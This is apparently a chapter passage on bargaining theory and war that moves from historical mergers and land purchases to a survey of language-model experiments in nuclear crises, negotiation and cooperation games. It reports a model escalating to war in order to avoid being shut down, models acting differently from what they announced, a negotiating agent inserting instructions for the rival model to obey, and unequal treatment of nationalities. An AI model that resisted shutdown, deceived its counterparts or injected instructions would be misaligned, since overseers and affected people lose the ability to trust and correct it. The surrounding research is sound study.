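The merger had abolished Syria's government but left its army largely intact, so Syrian officers could still end the union by force. The officers who had asked for the merger had misjudged how much influence Syrians would have. Better foresight might have stopped them from asking, or led them to demand guarantees first, but it would not have given Egypt a way to make those guarantees believable.

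### Buying land instead of fighting for it

Selling territory avoids most of these difficulties because the two sides don't have to govern anything together afterwards. In 1802 American farmers west of the Appalachian Mountains shipped their goods down the Mississippi through New Orleans. Spain still ran the port but had secretly agreed to return it, with the rest of Louisiana, to France. That October a Spanish official stopped Americans from storing goods there, and some senators called for taking the city by force. President Jefferson sent an envoy to help buy it instead. Napoleon offered the whole territory, and in 1803 the United States bought it for about $15 million.

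Napoleon had little to lose by selling Louisiana. Disease and the resistance of formerly enslaved people had destroyed his army in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, and he was about to go to war with Britain, which could easily have taken the territory. The sale also required no lasting promise from France, which mattered because Napoleon was breaking his promise to Spain never to give Louisiana to another country. Spain protested but was too weak to stop the sale. Native nations controlled most of the land and had no say in the sale, and the United States later fought several of them for it.

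A similar offer to Mexico failed. In 1845 President Polk sent an envoy who could offer at least $25 million for California and New Mexico. The Mexican government refused to receive him because its opponents considered any sale of land treason, and they overthrew the president within weeks anyway. War broke out in 1846. Mexico lost the land and received $15 million for it. Both countries would have done better with the proposed sale, but a Mexican leader who agreed to it would probably have lost power. The U.S. government met a similar refusal when it offered to buy the freedom of enslaved people in Delaware.

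### What might carry over to AI systems

The oil fields suggest that a deal is easiest when nobody knows who has the stronger position, or when everybody does. Two AIs that each know a great deal about themselves and little about each other would be in the difficult stage in between. They could get past it without years of wasteful delay by disclosing their strength in a way the other could verify. Or they could fix the terms before either learned how strong it was, like the companies that pooled before drilling. AIs built in different galaxies could not do this, because each would already know its own strength when they met.

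Two AIs could also merge more completely than two states. Syria's officers could rebel because they kept their troops and their loyalties, but an AI that shut down after handing over its resources would leave nobody to rebel. The union's promises to the Scottish church depended on what later parliaments wanted. If two AIs designed their successor to want what both had agreed, it would have no reason to break the terms.

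But litigants and oil companies could rely on a court far more powerful than either side, while two superintelligences might have to build their own. Most of the states in Parent's cases also had a common enemy, which gave them a reason to unite. Two AIs that together controlled everything would have no such enemy, so the gain from avoiding a war would have to be enough to make them merge. Their merger would also be harder to undo than the United Arab Republic was. That would make it more secure, but it would give each side more reason to hold out for a larger share, as the oil companies did when they knew that the first division would be permanent.

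## Tests of AI systems in crises and negotiations

If greater intelligence leads agents to settle their disputes, today's more capable AI systems should reach settlements more often than less capable ones. Most of the evidence comes from tests of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In these tests, the models play leaders of rival states, haggle over prices, or choose between cooperating and cheating. So far, the more capable models have not been consistently more peaceful, and the same model can appear peaceful in one test and warlike in another with different rules.

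### Simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Both sides moved at the same time. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to an all-out nuclear attack.

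In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. All-out nuclear war broke out three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times the simulation's random accidents turned an already extreme choice by GPT-5.2 into a full attack. Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions or withdrawals, and no model chose any of them. The most accommodating action any model took was returning its forces to their starting positions, which made up 6.9% of all choices.

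The models often did something other than what they had announced. Gemini's actions matched its announcements half the time, compared with 72% for Claude and 75% for GPT-5.2. Claude's pattern looked the most calculated. Its actions matched its announcements 84% of the time when little was at stake, but about two thirds of its more serious nuclear actions went further than it had announced. GPT-5.2 more often did less than it had threatened.

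The other side de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear threats and attacks whose aftermath Payne could track. He also concludes, largely from games that models played against themselves, that credible threats can hasten conflict.

| Model playing itself | How credible each side found the other | First nuclear step | Length of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | High | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
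| GPT-5.2 | High | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Low | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

This is thin evidence. The two GPT-5.2 players also found each other credible, but they played to the 40-turn limit and never went beyond a nuclear warning. The two Gemini players distrusted each other and were the quickest to take a nuclear step. The three games also used different scenarios. The games do show that credibility doesn't guarantee peace, since a side can be credibly aggressive as well as credibly restrained.

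### What the rules rewarded

In each turn of Payne's game, the side that escalated further took territory from its rival. A side won immediately if its lead grew large enough. Otherwise, the side ahead at the end won. Fighting wore down both armies but didn't shrink the prize, so the scoring left out the losses that create a bargaining range. A model might still have taken the deaths into account, but doing so would not have helped it win.

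The models also had no way to make a binding deal. One side could propose a ceasefire, but a side that held back while its rival attacked lost ground. The scenarios also discouraged concessions. In one, both leaders were told that allies would desert them if they backed down, and in another that failing to strike first meant certain destruction. Another rule gave threats against cities their full effect only after one side had used a nuclear weapon, which favoured sides that used one. No model made a concession, but under these conditions that is weak evidence that the models couldn't recognise a good compromise.

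GPT-5.2's results depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline. It lost all four open-ended games against the other models, and its peak level of escalation in them was typically to move tactical nuclear weapons forward. With a deadline, it won six games out of eight, and its peak typically fell between threatening major cities and issuing a final nuclear warning. Payne suspects that training had given the model a habit of restraint that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome.

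A simpler explanation is compatible with his. In one deadline scenario, whoever held more territory on the last turn took everything. A better reasoner would notice sooner that a side slightly behind near the end had nothing more to lose by gambling, and that its rival would have no later turn in which to retaliate.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute. When the players set their own goals, they avoided war, even after one side, Red, received new tactical nuclear weapons. When Red had orders to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

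League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their players described their moves freely instead of picking from a menu, so it isn't clear which difference from Payne's game kept the peace in the first two versions. Other researchers blame the models' training text, which contains a great deal of Cold War strategy. Still, the explanation from goals fits naturally with bargaining theory. An order to settle a dispute on one's own terms works much like a binding demand, and a player that obeys it can't accept most of the divisions that both sides would prefer to war. Similarly, *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which tests eight models on a dispute over Greenland, found that all eight escalated more when the scenario emphasised coercion.

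### Single decisions

A long game makes it hard to tell which feature caused an outcome, so some researchers ask models for one decision at a time. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios about crises, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They varied the country and the wording, and gave each version to each of eight models five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

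In the crisis scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. Each model recommended actual use in less than 2% of answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. GPT-5.2 was also tested in Payne's study, where it used nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline. The rates aren't directly comparable because each game contains many decisions, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the setting matters a great deal.

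The answers also varied between runs. A model gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the crisis questions, and for 24% of the questions it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If two such agents faced each other in a real crisis, each could know everything about the other's situation and still be unable to predict what the other would do.

The most encouraging result comes from a small check on the answer options. In arms control, the models had to choose between cooperating and refusing, and Gemini and GLM, a Chinese model, refused about 70% of the time. Jensen and colleagues then repeated a few questions with "none of the above" as an extra option. The models chose it in 14 of 24 answers to only three arms-control questions, and all 14 proposed to cooperate on certain conditions. Theorists think agents can overcome a commitment problem in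 roughly this way, although the models had no means of enforcing the conditions they proposed.

Chupilkin (2025), in *The Prompt War*, asked an older model, GPT-4o-mini, how strongly it favoured an invasion on a scale from 0 to 100. He used five kinds of conflict and varied seven facts about each, producing 640 versions, and ran each version 100 times. The average score was 35.

| Change in the scenario | Effect on the score |
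|---|---|
| High support for war at home | +26 |
| High chance of victory | +23 |
| Universal condemnation abroad | −9 |
| High military deaths | −8 |
| Severe economic damage | −7 |
| High civilian deaths | −6 |
| Closing window of opportunity | +1 |

Chupilkin finds it worrying that costs had so little effect on the model's choices. That isn't necessarily an error, since costs matter only relative to the stakes. The weight the model gave to public support is more troubling, because it suits a leader trying to stay in office more than one who cares about the whole country. The questions also let the model choose only whether to invade, and left out the option of making the other side an offer, which is the alternative that makes war puzzling.

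Chupilkin also gave one of the scenarios to four other models. A closing window of opportunity had a clear effect only on the two more advanced ones, raising Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by 19 points and GPT-4o's by nearly 2, from an average of only about 2. A model that understands power shifts better might well see more reason for a preventive war. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also less willing to invade when victory was likely, so it is hard to attribute its answers to sound strategic reasoning.

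### Whether abler models cooperate more

A later experiment, reported in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), allows a more direct comparison. Copies of the same model played a game with the payoff order of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round a player could attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. Four models played 20 games of each version.

| Version of the game | Games that ended in war |
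|---|---|
| Two players, unknown length | 65% |
| Two players, unknown length, with messages | 42.5% |
| Three players, unknown length | 81.3% |
| Two players who know there are ten rounds | 100% |

GPT-5 fought in 96.3% of its games, while OpenAI's smaller, less capable GPT-5 Mini fought in 75%. Anthropic's Sonnet fought least, in 32.5%. This ranking of the companies is nearly the reverse of Payne's, in which Claude Sonnet 4 was the most aggressive model in open-ended games and GPT-5.2 the most restrained.

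When the players knew that the game had ten rounds, correct reasoning led them to attack. Both should attack in the last round because there is no future to protect. That leaves nothing to protect in the ninth round either, and so on back to the first. Some models wrote out this argument in full, and three quarters of these wars began in the first round.

When the number of rounds was unknown, peace could also have been an equilibrium. In the earlier example of surprise attacks, each side gets 50 in a peaceful round and a lone attacker gets 70. With those payoffs and an even chance of another round each time, lasting peace is worth 100 on average. GPT-5 usually attacked anyway, and in one game it wrote that attacking would guarantee it avoided the worst outcome. That is a reasonable precaution against a stranger, but its opponent was another copy of GPT-5, so two agents that reasoned in the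 same way ended up with less than they could have had.

Fewer wars began when the models could exchange messages, seemingly because knowing that they would be able to talk made them more willing to wait. They could read each other's messages only from the second round on, yet 33 of the 34 wars in that version began in the first. So the drop in wars came almost entirely from choices the models made before they had heard from each other.

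Other comparisons also give little support to the idea that better reasoning is enough. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a study by Xu and colleagues in which stronger reasoning did not make 12 models less likely to take catastrophic actions in simulations. How developers train a model may matter more. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier wargame in which GPT-4-Base, the only model not trained further on human ratings of its answers, escalated most.

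Reasoning at greater length can make models more selfish. Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado, in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), gave models 100 points each, which they could keep or put into a common pool. The experimenters doubled the pool and divided it equally among the players. In a group of four, a player who contributes 100 points gets only 50 of them back, although everyone does better if all contribute than if none do. GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time, while o1, which reasons at length before it answers, contributed 20%.

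More capable models did better when cooperation could last. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Giorgio Piatti and colleagues had groups of models share a resource such as a fishery, which would run out if they took too much. Only the most powerful models ever sustained the resource, and the best did so in only about half of its runs. Higher-scoring students likewise cooperated more in games that rewarded lasting cooperation. GPT-5's early attacks in the game of unknown length don't fit this pattern, so the pattern is at best a tendency.

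### Bargaining, and reading each other's code

Commercial bargaining is a better test of compromise than a nuclear crisis, because both sides can gain and the experimenter carries out whatever deal they reach. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues held a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI agents, which then conducted more than 180,000 negotiations. Warm agents did better on all the main measures. Dominant agents were especially good at claiming a large share. Some agents used tricks that people can't use on each other, such as inserting instructions into a message for the other model to obey.

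A more capable agent can also get better terms for itself without making agreement more likely. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) had models buy and sell consumer goods for imaginary clients, and the stronger models got better prices from the weaker ones. Some agents also spent more than their budgets or accepted deals that made no sense for their clients. More capable agents should make fewer of these mistakes, but two equally capable agents would still have to agree on a price.

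Neither setting lets an agent check what the other knows or will do. Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner came closer in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), where models wrote programs to play for them and could read their opponents' programs. The experimenters guaranteed that each program was genuine. Some models wrote cooperative programs, as the theory of program equilibrium allows, while others wrote programs that exploited or deceived their opponents. Being able to read code therefore made a binding deal possible but did not ensure that models would choose it.

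### Recent models with different aims

In November 2026 the writer Samuel Fitoussi published *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, an informal test of newer models, including the Claude 5.5 family. In the scenario, an AI manages a crisis for a government after a minor naval incident. It can send a diplomatic protest or escalate, and escalating would create a 10% risk of war. Claude, GPT, Grok, Mistral and Kimi all chose the protest every time.

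Fitoussi then added that if the AI chose de-escalation again, parliament would permanently shut it down and replace it with equally competent diplomats. Grok now escalated in 299 of 300 runs, and kept doing so when escalation raised the risk of war to 60%. The other models almost never escalated. Grok's written reasoning usually mentioned staying in command, so its choice looks more like that of a dictator who starts a war to stay in power than a misjudgment of risk. A more intelligent agent with the same aim would presumably make the same choice.

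The models also differed in how they valued lives. In another scenario, the only way to save the country's own civilians was a strike that would kill enemy civilians. Claude and GPT always refused once the strike would kill three enemy civilians for each person saved, while Grok still attacked in 41% of runs when it would kill thirty for each one saved. Claude Sonnet 5.5 also treated nationalities unequally. It struck China in 10 of 12 runs when it played the United States, but never struck the United States when it played China in the same scenario. It justified each choice with a moral argument that did not mention nationality. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern.

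This experiment, from a personal blog, used only a handful of scenarios, and small changes in wording might alter the results. But Grok's reversal is too large to be chance. It also shows that a model can appear entirely peaceful until it is tested in a scenario where it has its own stake in the outcome.

### Forecasting conflict

The LessWrong commenter expected superintelligences to avoid war because they would agree on who would win. ForecastBench, an ongoing test by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI and human forecasts of future events, including armed clashes. It scores forecasts by their squared error, so lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025 the best language model scored 0.101, and superforecasters, people with an outstanding forecasting record, scored 0.081. If the trend at the time continued, models would match superforecasters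 around the end of 2026.

An AI that forecast as well as the best humans would still have a lot of room for error in a crisis. In Payne's games, Claude predicted its rivals best, with an average error of 85 points on a scale of up to 1,000. But it used this skill to win, and was the most consistently aggressive of the three models. Forecasts also failed when a rival's incentives changed. In two games with deadlines, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 tended not to carry out its threats and predicted that it would show restraint, just before GPT-5.2 launched its heaviest attack.

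Models can also interpret the same events differently. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) asked several models about the war with Iran as it unfolded. They tended to agree that nuclear threats were far more likely than a nuclear explosion, but disagreed about whether Iran would formally leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Gemini 3.1 Flash expected the war to end such restraints, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 argued that the diplomatic consequences of leaving would still deter Iran. Neither model was hiding information from the other, so the disagreement probably came from different starting assumptions.

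### Inferring from these models to far more capable ones

A test of this kind can prove that a failure is possible. Grok's behaviour, for example, refutes the claim that a capable model will always choose the option with less risk of war. It is much harder to prove from such a test that a failure will persist as models improve, or that a model will remain peaceful outside the test.

Running more games doesn't solve this because, as League and Dawson point out, a thousand games with one model only measure that model's biases more precisely. An essay in War on the Rocks notes that there is also little to check the results against, since states have never fought a nuclear war with each other. Models may sometimes repeat what happened in history instead of reasoning about the case they are given. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had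 happened earlier in the game. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, adds that when a language model also acts as umpire, it decides what happens as well as what the players attempt, so the umpire can cause the escalation. He thinks such wargames are useful for exposing failures but can't establish that a system is safe.

However clever a model is, it can't invent ways to prove that its private information is true or to bind itself to a deal if it has to pick from a fixed list of actions. This is the larger problem with these tests, as it was with the experiments with students.

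A better test would start from a game whose solution we know. In the earlier example, where B's cost of war is either 5 or 25 and A thinks both equally likely, two perfect reasoners fight half the time. If stronger models came closer to that rate, they would be reasoning better without being more peaceful. The experimenters could then let B prove its cost, or let both sides sign conditional promises, and see whether stronger models made better use of these tools. The experimenters would have to stop supplying the tools to learn whether the models could build their own and trust those built by their rivals.
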